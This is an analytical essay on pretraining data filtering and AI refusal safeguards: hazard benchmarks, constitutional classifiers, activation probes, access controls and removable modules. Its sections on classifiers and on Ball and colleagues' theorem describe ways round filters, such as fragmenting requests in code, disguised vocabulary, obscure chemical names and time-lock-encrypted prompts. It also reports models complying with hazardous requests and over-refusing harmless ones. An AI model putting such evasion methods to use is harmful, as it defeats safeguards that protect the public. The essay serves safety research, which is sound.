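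Medicine is a good stand-in for hazardous knowledge when measuring how much a filter removes, but it is an easier test of refusals. It is a large subject with thousands of words of its own, so a filter that removes it leaves an obvious gap. A hazardous laboratory protocol may use almost the same vocabulary as vaccine research, so if a filter removed only the protocol, every word in a request for it might still be familiar to the model.

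A filter that misses some hazardous text would weaken the signal further. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data and treated the rest as harmless, as a developer with incomplete labels would have to. On the subjects the filter was meant to remove, the filtered models performed like an unfiltered model with 85% of the training. The vocabulary of those subjects would probably be familiar to such a model. It might still learn to refuse, but only in the way an unfiltered model does.

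The harmless questions were also very different from the medical ones. Rathi and Radford had removed medical questions from Alpaca, so a model could do well by separating questions about illness from requests for travel plans, for example. Harmless questions about hazardous biology are harder to separate because students and scientists use many of the same terms as people with bad intentions. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for refusals in biology, addresses the problem of refusing dangerous information without withholding beneficial science. In the medical experiment, a harder test would have used questions about animal behaviour or non-medical biochemistry, which the filter was supposed to keep.

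Adding harmless questions of that kind to the refusal training can help an ordinary model learn more precisely which questions to refuse. It might help a filtered model less, because the examples would teach it which familiar questions to answer but couldn't easily teach it to distinguish between two questions it doesn't understand.

The researchers' definition of medicine excluded psychiatry, pregnancy, childcare and public health, so text on these subjects should have remained in the training data. If the token-removal model refuses questions because their subjects are unfamiliar, it should refuse questions about depression or pregnancy less reliably than questions about blood clots. Sorting the same models' refusals by subject would test this.

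The results are harder to extrapolate because the models are small. The gap in probe accuracy closed as the models grew, which is encouraging. However, a larger model would also learn more from any medical text the filter missed, which could make the subject more familiar to it.

### Has anyone tested refusals on hazardous subjects?

Nobody seems to have replicated the refusal experiment yet. Glarou and Jaggi come closest. They also removed medical tokens from the pretraining data and trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters, but their main experiments measured medical knowledge and how much retraining it took to restore it, not refusals.

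Studies of more dangerous subjects have also concentrated on capability. Roland and colleagues filtered out virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics and trained models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their models were larger and their subjects more realistic than those in the medical experiment. They measured how well the models predicted text, and say they don't know whether later training in following instructions would strengthen or weaken the separation between subjects. Anthropic aimed to lower scores on tests of harmful capabilities while keeping harmless ones, an objective that a model can meet without recognizing any hazardous requests.

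According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model gpt-oss and halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. It then trained the model to refuse unsafe requests. But even a very high refusal rate wouldn't show how the filtering affected refusals, because that requires a comparison with an unfiltered model that had the same refusal training.

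The models from *Deep Ignorance* would suit such a comparison because the filtered and unfiltered versions are otherwise alike and large enough to learn some hazardous biology. Researchers could give each version the same refusal training, then ask it hazardous questions and harmless questions about closely related biology, both without and with a relevant paper in the prompt.

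## Which refusals need detailed knowledge of the hazard?

An assistant for the public has to refuse some questions about a subject and answer the rest, unlike the models in Rathi and Radford's experiment. How much it must know to do this depends on what reveals that a question is dangerous.

### Five kinds of request

| The request | What reveals the danger | Could a model without the technical knowledge cope? |
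|---|---|---|
| States a harmful purpose | Ordinary words about hurting people | Yes |
| Names a notorious subject | News, history and fiction | Usually, but it would refuse too much |
| Involves a hazard that only specialists know | Technical knowledge | Only by being wary of everything unfamiliar |
| Is a harmless-looking step in a harmful project | The other steps, and knowing where they lead | Rarely |
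| Comes from someone who hasn't noticed a danger | Knowledge of that danger | No |

Someone who asks how to poison a neighbour without getting caught has made their harmful intent clear. A model needs only a general idea of poison and crime to recognize that intent, and a filter on weapons science would not remove this general knowledge.

Hazardous requests about notorious subjects, such as nerve agents, are nearly as easy to recognize if the filter keeps news and history in the training data. But a model that has learned only the deadly reputation of nerve agents will probably refuse too much, because it can't tell whether a question about how hospitals treat exposure would help an attacker.

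A request about a hazard that only specialists know may look to everyone else like any other technical question. A model that has never learned the name of a dangerous compound can't tell from the name that the request is hazardous. Refusing every request that contains an unfamiliar chemical term would block many legitimate questions, because most such terms refer to substances that people have good reasons to ask about.

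A harmful project can also consist of steps that look harmless individually. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for AI research agents that checks each action against all the earlier ones. It caught 78.8% of the dangerous sequences that a step-by-step monitor had missed. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from not seeing the other steps. But a safeguard must still work out where the steps lead, and this one used a language model with its scientific knowledge intact to do so.

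In the last case, the person who wants to clean a litter box with bleach means no harm. They need a warning, which a polite refusal doesn't provide.

### Hazards under unfamiliar names

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on *SoSBench*, a set of 3,000 requests about hazards that often take some expertise to recognize. They collected terms that regulations class as hazardous, looked up technical alternatives such as chemical formulas, and had a language model turn them into requests, 500 in each of six sciences. They told it to make the requests look innocent to a layperson but not to an expert. Another language model judged whether each answer violated a policy against harmful help.

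OpenAI's GPT-4.1 violated the policy in 50.3% of its answers, although its rate can be as low as zero on AdvBench, an older set of plainly worded harmful requests. Across the general-purpose models, the rate ranged from 10.6% to 87.8%. These figures probably overstate how often models fail on specialist questions, because Jiang and colleagues favoured requests that three small models had answered harmfully.

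They also had GPT-4.1 rate how hard each request was to understand and to answer. Only 9.8% took professional-level knowledge to understand, while 56.8% took graduate-level expertise to answer. This supports the hope that recognizing a hazard takes less knowledge than helping with it. But only 28.0% of the requests named the hazard in plain language, and a model that had learned about hazards only from newspapers would have trouble with most of the rest.

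A more direct test is to ask about the same substance under two names. Han, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this in *ChemSafetyBench* with about 1,700 chemicals, most of them hazardous. They asked models how to make a substance, then repeated the request with a less familiar name. The less familiar names produced considerably more unsafe answers, and were more effective than an automated jailbreaking program. The chemistry in the answers also tended to get worse. We would expect this if the models no longer fully recognized the substance, and a filtered model might fail in the same way.

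The models also did badly on yes-or-no questions about the chemicals' hazards, and even the best of them, GPT-4o, did little better than guessing. Han and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little text about these substances, since much of it is in databases with restricted access. If so, those restrictions unintentionally filtered the training data. In a small trial, GPT-4o answered more accurately when given a search engine and Wikipedia, which fits this explanation. The models were from 2024, and later ones probably know many more of the names.

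A filtered model may not be able to recognize hazardous requests by noticing that it doesn't know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how small models from three families refuse unsafe requests and unanswerable questions, such as questions about something fictional. Both kinds of refusal shifted the models' activations in similar directions. But a linear probe trained to detect unanswerable questions was only 58% to 63% accurate at detecting unsafe ones, where guessing gives 50%. A probe trained on unsafe requests was 80% to 86% accurate on unanswerable questions.

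So training a model to admit ignorance may make it more likely to decline requests without making it much better at detecting danger. The unsafe requests in this study ranged from private data to hacking, and the result may differ for laboratory hazards.

### Did not know, or knew and complied?

A model may give a harmful answer because it failed to recognize the hazard, or because it recognized the hazard and helped anyway. Only the first is evidence that the model needs more knowledge. Some failures do look like ignorance. In *SciKnowEval*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) concluded that OpenAI's o1, which considers safety rules before it answers, could still give harmful answers because it didn't know enough about uncommon toxic compounds and viruses.

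Many other failures happened in models that probably had the knowledge they needed to refuse. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet violated the policy in 42.7% of its SoSBench answers when it responded almost at once, and in 14.1% when it thought at length first. Thinking adds no facts to a model's weights, so the model apparently already had the knowledge to refuse most of the requests it had answered without thinking. Thinking may also have made it more cautious about everything, which SoSBench can't rule out because it contains no harmless questions.

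Jailbreaks provide further evidence, because they make a model comply more often without changing what it knows. On a subset of 300 requests, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick violated the policy 28% of the time without a jailbreak and at least 80% of the time under each of three jailbreaks. GPT-4.1's violation rate also differed by subject, at 85.0% in pharmacology and 31.4% in chemistry. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for that difference, since many of the pharmacology requests were about making controlled drugs, which is a kind of chemistry. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier safety tests had covered pharmacology less, so developers may have done less to train refusals there.

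The same team asked five models whether they could answer harmless questions about the terms in the hazardous requests. When a model had responded safely, it usually said it had the relevant knowledge, so ignorance explained few of the safe responses. But models can be wrong about what they know, and this test covered only the safe responses. Repeating the test for the harmful responses would help show how many of the hazards the models had failed to recognize.

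### Do models that know more refuse more accurately?

The best-informed models are often not the best at refusing, which suggests that knowledge isn't the main limit on recognition. GPT-4o ranked well above Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on SciKnowEval's tests of scientific memory, but Feng and colleagues found that it often failed to refuse harmful questions, while Gemini refused 100% of those in biology and 81.9% in chemistry. On SoSBench, six models with extra scientific training had violation rates between 59.3% and 91.5%, no better than those of many general-purpose models. Such training can make a model less likely to refuse, so these results don't show that scientific knowledge itself makes a model less safe.

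Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, measured over-refusal as well. Their benchmark has 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 disciplines, and 600 harmless ones that reuse the alarming words of hazardous questions but ask about defence, detection or emergency response. Selectivity is again the difference between the two refusal rates:

| Model | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions refused | Selectivity (points) |
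|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 16.8% | 65.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 74.4% | 21.8% | 52.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 8.8% | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6% | 56.7% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 26.0% | −7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% | 74.8% | −20.3 |

Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, surely knows less science than Claude Opus, but it was far more selective in what it refused. Claude Sonnet refused harmless questions more often than hazardous ones. That could happen if its refusals depend heavily on alarming words, since all the harmless questions contain them by design and some hazardous questions, such as those about law or economics, may contain few. A company's service may also block questions before the model answers, in which case the figures partly describe a separate filter.

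Refusing is only one way for a model to be safe, and GPT-5.4 did better on another measure. Li and colleagues also scored answers for harm from 0 to 5, based on how severe the question was and how practical and novel the answer was. GPT-5.4's answers to hazardous questions averaged 1.78, the lowest of the 19 standard models, while those from o3, which refused the most, averaged 3.37. GPT-5.4 apparently answers many hazardous questions without giving much practical help. A filtered model might get a similar score because it lacks the knowledge to give practical help.

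These comparisons don't show that a model can recognize hazardous requests without detailed knowledge of the hazard. As far as anyone has reported, they involve models trained on a great deal of science, and the differences between them seem to come mostly from how their developers trained them to refuse. Above a certain level, more knowledge may make little difference to recognition, but a model below that level could still do badly.

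### The cost of a less informed judge

Suppose people ask a model 10,000 biology questions, 100 of them hazardous. If the model refused every biology question, it would stop all 100 hazardous questions but also block 9,900 harmless ones. A well-informed judge that caught 90% of the hazardous questions and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones would stop 90 and block 495.

Even this judge is wrong in 85% of its refusals, because harmless questions far outnumber hazardous ones. But refusing every question would stop only 10 more hazardous ones while blocking another 9,405 harmless ones, or about 940 for each additional hazardous one stopped.

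Now suppose that the judge gives every question a danger score. The scores of the harmless questions form a bell curve, and those of the hazardous questions form another curve of the same width, centred on a higher score. The better the judge understands biology, the further apart the curves are. For the well-informed judge, the centres are 2.9 standard deviations apart. As its knowledge declines and the curves move together, a developer can either let more hazards through or block more harmless questions:

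| Distance between the curves | Hazards stopped, if the judge blocks 495 harmless questions | Harmless questions blocked, if the judge stops 90 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 90 | 495 |
| 2 | 64 | about 2,340 |
| 1 | 26 | about 6,050 |
| 0 | 5 | 8,910 |

In the bottom row, the judge can only identify a question as biology, so it does no better than refusing at random. Rathi and Radford's small token-filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so they may have been near this level within medicine.

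How far the curves move together depends on the questions. If most of the 100 hazardous questions state a harmful purpose, a judge could lose nearly all its technical knowledge and stay close to the top row. If most involve specialist hazards, it will drop quickly. No benchmark shows the mix of hazardous questions that real users ask. SoSBench and SciHazard can't show it because language models wrote their questions.

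### Refusing for a reason

A model that has learned to refuse particular requests may mishandle a new one. If it has also learned why those requests are dangerous, it might apply the same reasoning to cases that were not in its training.

Some evidence suggests that reasons carry over in this way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though advising someone else is a rather different task. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results on separate audits.

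1a3orn's essay *Ethics-based refusals without ethics-based refusal training* (2025) reports a similar effect for refusals. Fine-tuning a model to explain why something was wrong made the model more likely to refuse to help with it, even though the training deliberately left out refusals.

Neither experiment involved hazardous science or a filtered model. To refuse a specialist request for a reason, a model needs both a principle, such as not helping anyone make a weapon that could kill thousands, and the knowledge that a particular compound is such a weapon. Training on reasons can teach the principle. But if a filter has removed the fact about the compound, even a model that has learned the principle well may answer the question, because it doesn't recognize that the principle applies.

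Reasons should therefore help a filtered model most when the request reveals the danger in ordinary words. They could also help when the model lacks relevant knowledge, since a model that understands why dangerous chemistry matters might ask what an unfamiliar compound is for or look up its hazards before answering. The trial with GPT-4o and a search engine suggests that searching can work, though it may also return the details that the filter removed.

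A good explanation needs facts too. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, many responses were neither harmful nor refusals. One model, for example, said that intercepting network traffic without permission is illegal and then suggested ways to protect a network. A model that had never learned about network attacks could give the same legal warning, but it would struggle to give useful advice on protecting a network.

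### If a model can't help, does its judgment matter?

People who favour filtering can answer that a model needs less judgment if it has less hazardous knowledge to reveal. Jiang and colleagues found some support for this when they tested models before and after unlearning with RMU. In biology, the violation rate fell from 79.2% to 57.2% for Mixtral and from 93.0% to 87.0% for the smaller Zephyr. The benefit barely extended to other subjects, and Mixtral's overall rate fell only from 80.6% to 77.5%.

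It is unclear what the unlearned models did instead of helping. The judge's instructions list only two kinds of safe response, a plain refusal and a refusal with safe advice, and gibberish is neither. Some of the improvement may therefore come from broken answers that the judge counted as safe. The test also had no harmless biology questions, so it can't show whether the models became more selective.

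The argument is weakest for agents, since a filtered model can use hazardous text it finds by searching. Agents also refuse less often. On SciHazard, o3 refused 82.2% of hazardous questions as an ordinary chatbot but 45.0% in its "deep research" version, which searches the web and writes a report. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate fell from 53.7% to 12.1% when Li and colleagues ran it inside WebThinker, a research program.

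Refusals of harmless questions also fell, from 16.8% to zero for o3 and from 54.7% to zero for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 became more selective as an agent: the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless questions rose from −1.0 to 12.1 points. The agents had therefore not simply lost the ability to recognize hazards. A plausible explanation is that instructions to complete a research task made them less likely to refuse anything. Such instructions would probably have the same effect on a filtered model used as an agent, in addition to any difficulty it had recognizing the hazard.

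It is less clear that searching makes the answers themselves more dangerous. For hazardous questions that Gemini did not refuse, the harm score rose from 2.33 to 3.01 in its deep research version, and Li and colleagues suggest that the search supplied hazardous knowledge the model lacked. But the score for o3 fell from 3.37 to 2.93, and the score for DeepSeek-R1 in WebThinker hardly changed. The comparison is imperfect because each system answered a different set of questions. Search should matter more for a filtered model, because it can supply more of what the model lacks, but these tests didn't include one.

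### Lost warnings

If a user already plans to do something dangerous, a model that doesn't know about the hazard can fail them by answering the question as asked.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2024) tests whether models notice dangers in laboratories. It contains 765 multiple-choice questions on laboratory safety and 404 realistic scenarios in which models must list the hazards or predict the consequences of an action. GPT-4o answered up to 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. But no model scored above 70% at identifying hazards in the scenarios, where models had to think of the dangers themselves.

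The models were best at listing the most common hazards, with an average score of 70.3%, and worst at pointing out what someone might do wrong, with 52.9%. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, partly because it wrote longer lists. It fell behind GPT-4o when both had to name the same number of hazards.

Missing knowledge explains only some of these failures. Hints raised the accuracy of Vicuna 13B, a weak open model, by up to 22.8 points on the multiple-choice questions. They made little difference to the leading models, or made them slightly worse, which suggests that those models already had most of the facts. Zhou and colleagues found that the most common problem in the wrong answers they examined was setting the wrong priorities, such as dwelling on a dramatic hazard and neglecting a more likely one. A filtered model would probably resemble Vicuna on the subjects its filter had removed, and might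 also have trouble with priorities.

The scenario scores may also overstate how often users would get a warning. Zhou and colleagues explicitly asked the models to list the risks. Someone who hasn't noticed a danger will instead ask how to speed up the experiment or clean the equipment, so the model has to recognize the hazard without being asked about it.

Refusal tests don't detect this kind of failure. A careless student means no harm, so a benchmark for over-refusal would count any answer to the student's question as a success, including one that leaves out the warning. A developer who filtered a model and then measured only refusals and over-refusals could conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

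Supplying the facts when the user asks may not be enough to restore the warnings. Zhou and colleagues found that retrieved documents often made models perform worse, whereas fine-tuning on laboratory safety substantially improved the smaller models. A developer could also try to keep safety text in the training data, since a warning never to mix two substances is much less useful to an attacker than a procedure for combining them. However, a filter as strict as the stricter one in *Deep Ignorance* would probably discard much of that text.

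## Can a separate classifier or a restricted model hold the knowledge instead?

A developer can keep hazardous knowledge out of the public model and still use it to recognize hazardous requests by putting it in a separate system, such as a classifier that reads each conversation and only decides whether to block it. The classifier can contain a lot of information about dangerous chemistry without revealing it, because users get only a yes or no from it. The developer could also keep a second model that includes the hazardous knowledge for people it has vetted.

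AI companies already use classifiers and vetting, but they use them with public models that still know a good deal about the hazardous subjects. This experience is only indirect evidence of how well the same measures would work with a filtered model.

### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trains classifiers to detect requests for help with weapons:

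1. Write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts explaining how to purify controlled chemicals.
2. Take a "helpful-only" model, which has had no training in refusal, and have it write requests in every category and then answer them.
3. Multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreaks.
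4. Fine-tune one language model to judge users' requests and another to judge the answers, adding plenty of harmless text to both training sets.

The classifier for answers estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Step 2 requires a model with hazardous knowledge. A filtered model would leave out compounds missing from its training data, and many of its harmful answers would be wrong, so the classifier would learn to detect the wrong text. A developer who filters the public model therefore still needs an unfiltered one to write the examples.

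It is less clear how much the classifier itself must know. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned theirs from ordinary Claude models, and larger models made better classifiers when the training data stayed the same. That could be because they knew more, or because they were better at recognizing disguised requests. In Longpre's experiments on toxic text, fine-tuning on labelled examples did not fully make up for what a filter had removed, which suggests that a classifier built from a filtered model would be somewhat worse. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models as classifiers on the same data.

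### What the classifiers stop and what they cost

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous subject. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product.

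For the next version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content and adjusted the blocking thresholds. Together, the model and its new classifiers blocked more than 95% of automated attacks involving chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model's refusal training alone. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations, and by more for questions about chemistry.

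*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the earlier classifiers. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long computer program and ask the model to reassemble them. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that a classifier checking only the answer would not flag it. Disguises also make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another.

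The team responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. To save money, they then put a cheaper check in front of it, so that the expensive classifier reads only suspicious conversations. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions:

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
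|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower cost. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the last system, two in the exchange classifier and five in the two-classifier system. These counts are so small that the differences in security could be due to chance.

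A refusal rate of 0.05% across all queries could be much higher for queries about dangerous subjects, which most people never ask about. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, estimates that 0.85% of queries to Claude concern the biology of pathogens. If all the refusals fell on those queries, the classifiers would block about 6% of them. That is an upper limit, since the classifiers also cover chemical and nuclear weapons, but a virologist might well notice refusals that few other users see.

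### Reading the guarded model's activations

The last system in the table begins with a linear probe on the activations in every layer of the guarded model. The probe adds very little computation because the model already computes those activations. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system averages the probe's scores over successive tokens so that a single alarming word doesn't trigger it. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

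In tests on about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together did much better than either alone. They tended to make different mistakes. A plausible reason is that a model has to work out which chemical a riddle refers to before it can answer, and the probe can then detect the result. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier.

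A probe can use only the distinctions that the guarded model makes, which is a problem if the model never learned the subject. Probes on Rathi and Radford's small token-filtered models could recognize medical text but had trouble telling medical fields apart. A probe on a filtered model would therefore probably detect that a conversation is about virology, but might not distinguish vaccine research from an attempt to make a virus more dangerous.

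If the filtered model can't solve the riddle, the probe's failure does little harm, because the model can't give a useful answer either. The risk is greater when a user pastes in a technical paper. The model may then be able to help, and its activations will contain information about the subject, but perhaps not about its danger. One could test this by giving filtered models hazardous and harmless papers and fitting probes to tell the two kinds of paper apart.

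A separate classifier avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the guarded model has learned. It takes more compute than a probe, but a filtered model needs it more than an ordinary model does.

### Can a filter be weaker than the model it guards?

A separate classifier is usually smaller than the model it guards, since a second model of the same size would roughly double the computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter can't be guaranteed to work for every model. Given any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

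The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. A standard one is to calculate:

r^(2^t) mod n

This means squaring a number r, then squaring the result, and so on t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The number n is the product of two primes that only the setter knows.

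Suppose r is 2, n is 77 and t is 10. Someone who doesn't know the primes squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The setter knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so can subtract multiples of 6 × 10 = 60 from the exponent. The exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and t equal to a trillion, the setter needs a few thousand multiplications, while everyone else needs a trillion, one after another.

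An attacker can use such a puzzle to get a harmful request past a filter:

1. The attacker encrypts the request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. The attacker writes an innocent prompt, letting these digits make choices that would otherwise be random. For example, if "please" and "kindly" are equally likely, the next digit decides between them.
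3. The model works backwards from the wording to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish these digits from random ones, and the prompt looks like any other innocent prompt.

The theorem shows that such a model could exist, not that any developer has trained one, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary language model doesn't search its prompts for hidden digits and then perform a trillion squarings, so the theorem doesn't predict how often attacks on Anthropic's classifiers will succeed. But real attacks exploit a smaller version of the same gap when a model can solve a riddle that its classifier can't, which is a good reason not to make the classifier much weaker than the model.

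That gap is in computation, not in knowledge of hazards, so a filter that contained every known fact about weapons would still miss the hidden request if it was too slow. The construction also requires that the model be able to give a harmful answer to the hidden request. A model that lacks the hazardous knowledge can't do that unless the request supplies the information.

The theorem doesn't cover probes either, because its filter can't access the model's internals while in use. If the model solves the puzzle, a probe might detect the decrypted request in the model's activations, though nothing guarantees this.

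Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check answers, even filters that run for longer than the model does. Their proof hides what makes an answer harmful behind a puzzle that the filter can't solve in time. That seems a poor description of weapons instructions, which a person must be able to read and follow. They conclude more broadly that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. This is justified if it means that no external filter comes with a general guarantee, but it doesn't follow that external filters are useless in practice.

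### Who gets the complete model?

A developer can also find out who is asking. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants to help a virus evade the immune system. Even perfect knowledge of biology wouldn't be enough to determine which of them sent the question.

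Wybitul proposes a system that sorts answers into categories and checks whether the user has permission to see them. Laboratory protocols for gene editing might require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. The classifier then has to recognize only the subject, which may be possible even with little knowledge of it. Wybitul concedes that the scheme links people's identities to their questions, and that some legitimate researchers live in countries where they can't get the certificates.

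A developer could offer a separate model to vetted users, such as the version for registered scientists that Kyle O'Brien suggests. The developer would make it by training a copy of the filtered public model on the removed text. Jailbreaking the public model would reveal little, because that model lacks the hazardous knowledge. However, the developer would have to pay to maintain two models, and the scientists' version may be less capable than one trained on everything from the start. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that models may benefit less from text added after pretraining.

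Anthropic instead releases a single model as two products with different safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing beneficial work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos.

When Anthropic launched the original Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than simply blocking them. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. At first it applied to most requests about biology and chemistry, because the company was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about bioweapons was enough. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about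 85% but still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September version says that its cybersecurity classifiers still block some harmless uses, though they make fewer mistakes than at Fable 5's launch.

Anthropic was thus able to change, within two months, what the public could ask, whereas a developer who had filtered the training data would have needed to train the model further. The disadvantage is that the public model contains all the hazardous knowledge, so a user who gets past the classifiers may reach all of it. Over 1,000 hours of attacks on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in a public contest produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

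Passing requests to another model could also supply warnings that a filtered model can no longer give. If a better-informed model received the question about bleach and the litter box, it could explain the danger. But something would have to flag the question first, and a classifier trained on a constitution about weapons would be unlikely to do so.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

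Gradient routing aims to produce the complete and the reduced model in one training run. A gradient is the set of changes to a model's weights that a training example calls for, and gradient routing controls which weights each example can change. *Beyond Data Filtering* tests a version called Selective Gradient Masking, which reserves a small part of the network for the forget domain and treats three groups of text differently:

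- Text labelled as belonging to the forget domain changes only the reserved weights.
- Some text labelled as harmless is processed with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- The remaining, unlabelled text can change all the weights.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero in the public version and leaves them in place in the restricted one.

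Missing labels harm this method less than they harm filtering. Once the reserved part begins to specialize, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. The researchers tested this by training a model on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model's Spanish was about as good as an ordinary model's would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

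They also removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same amount as after strict filtering and seven times as much as after RMU. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. But the model had only 254 million parameters, and they measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could answer dangerous questions.

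The removable modules that Roland and colleagues trained also work better than filtering when labels are missing. When half the data was unlabelled, switching off the modules left the model about as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model with 60% of the training, while filtering left it about as good as one with 85%. A developer can also switch on any combination of modules, so four modules give 16 versions of the model.

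The reduced version of such a model has the same difficulty recognizing hazards as a filtered model. Wybitul suggests using the modules as detectors. If a model must activate its virology module to answer a question, a separate program could detect this and check the user's permission. An attacker who prevented the module from activating would also lose access to its knowledge. Wybitul describes this idea as entirely theoretical. If the user pastes in a virology paper, the model may be able to answer without the module, so the program could miss the request.

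### When users have the weights

Classifiers, identity checks and switchable modules work only if the developer controls the computer that runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifier. Developers can also remove knowledge from the weights before release, by filtering or by deleting modules as Roland and colleagues propose, and this continues to work until someone retrains the model.

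A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can put a classifier in front of it, but people who download the model can run it without the classifier. Publishing a well-informed classifier could even increase the risk. If the developer built it from a model that knew the subject, its weights probably still contain much of that knowledge, and someone could retrain it to write answers.

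Thieves who copy a hosted model's weights can also run it without safeguards. Jerry Wei counted protection against stolen weights among filtering's potential strengths, though he doubted that filtering was right for Anthropic.

The arrangements differ in what is left when one layer fails:

| Arrangement | Who holds the knowledge | Who recognizes the hazard | What happens if a layer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
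| Complete model with a classifier | The public model, and probably the classifier | Both | If the classifier misses a request, only refusal training is left |
| Filtered model alone | Nobody, until a user supplies it | The public model, from general clues | If it misses a request, it can help only with what the user supplies |
| Filtered model with a well-informed classifier | The classifier | Mainly the classifier | If the classifier misses a request, the model still lacks the knowledge, unless the user supplies it |
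| Filtered model for the public, complete model for vetted users | The restricted model | The people who vet users, plus any safeguards on each model | If vetting fails, an attacker gets the complete model |
| One model with two sets of safeguards | Both versions | Classifiers for the public, vetting for the rest | If either fails, an attacker can reach the knowledge |
| Open-weight model with the knowledge removed | Nobody, until someone retrains it | The public model, if its refusal training survives | If someone restores the knowledge, no external safeguard remains |
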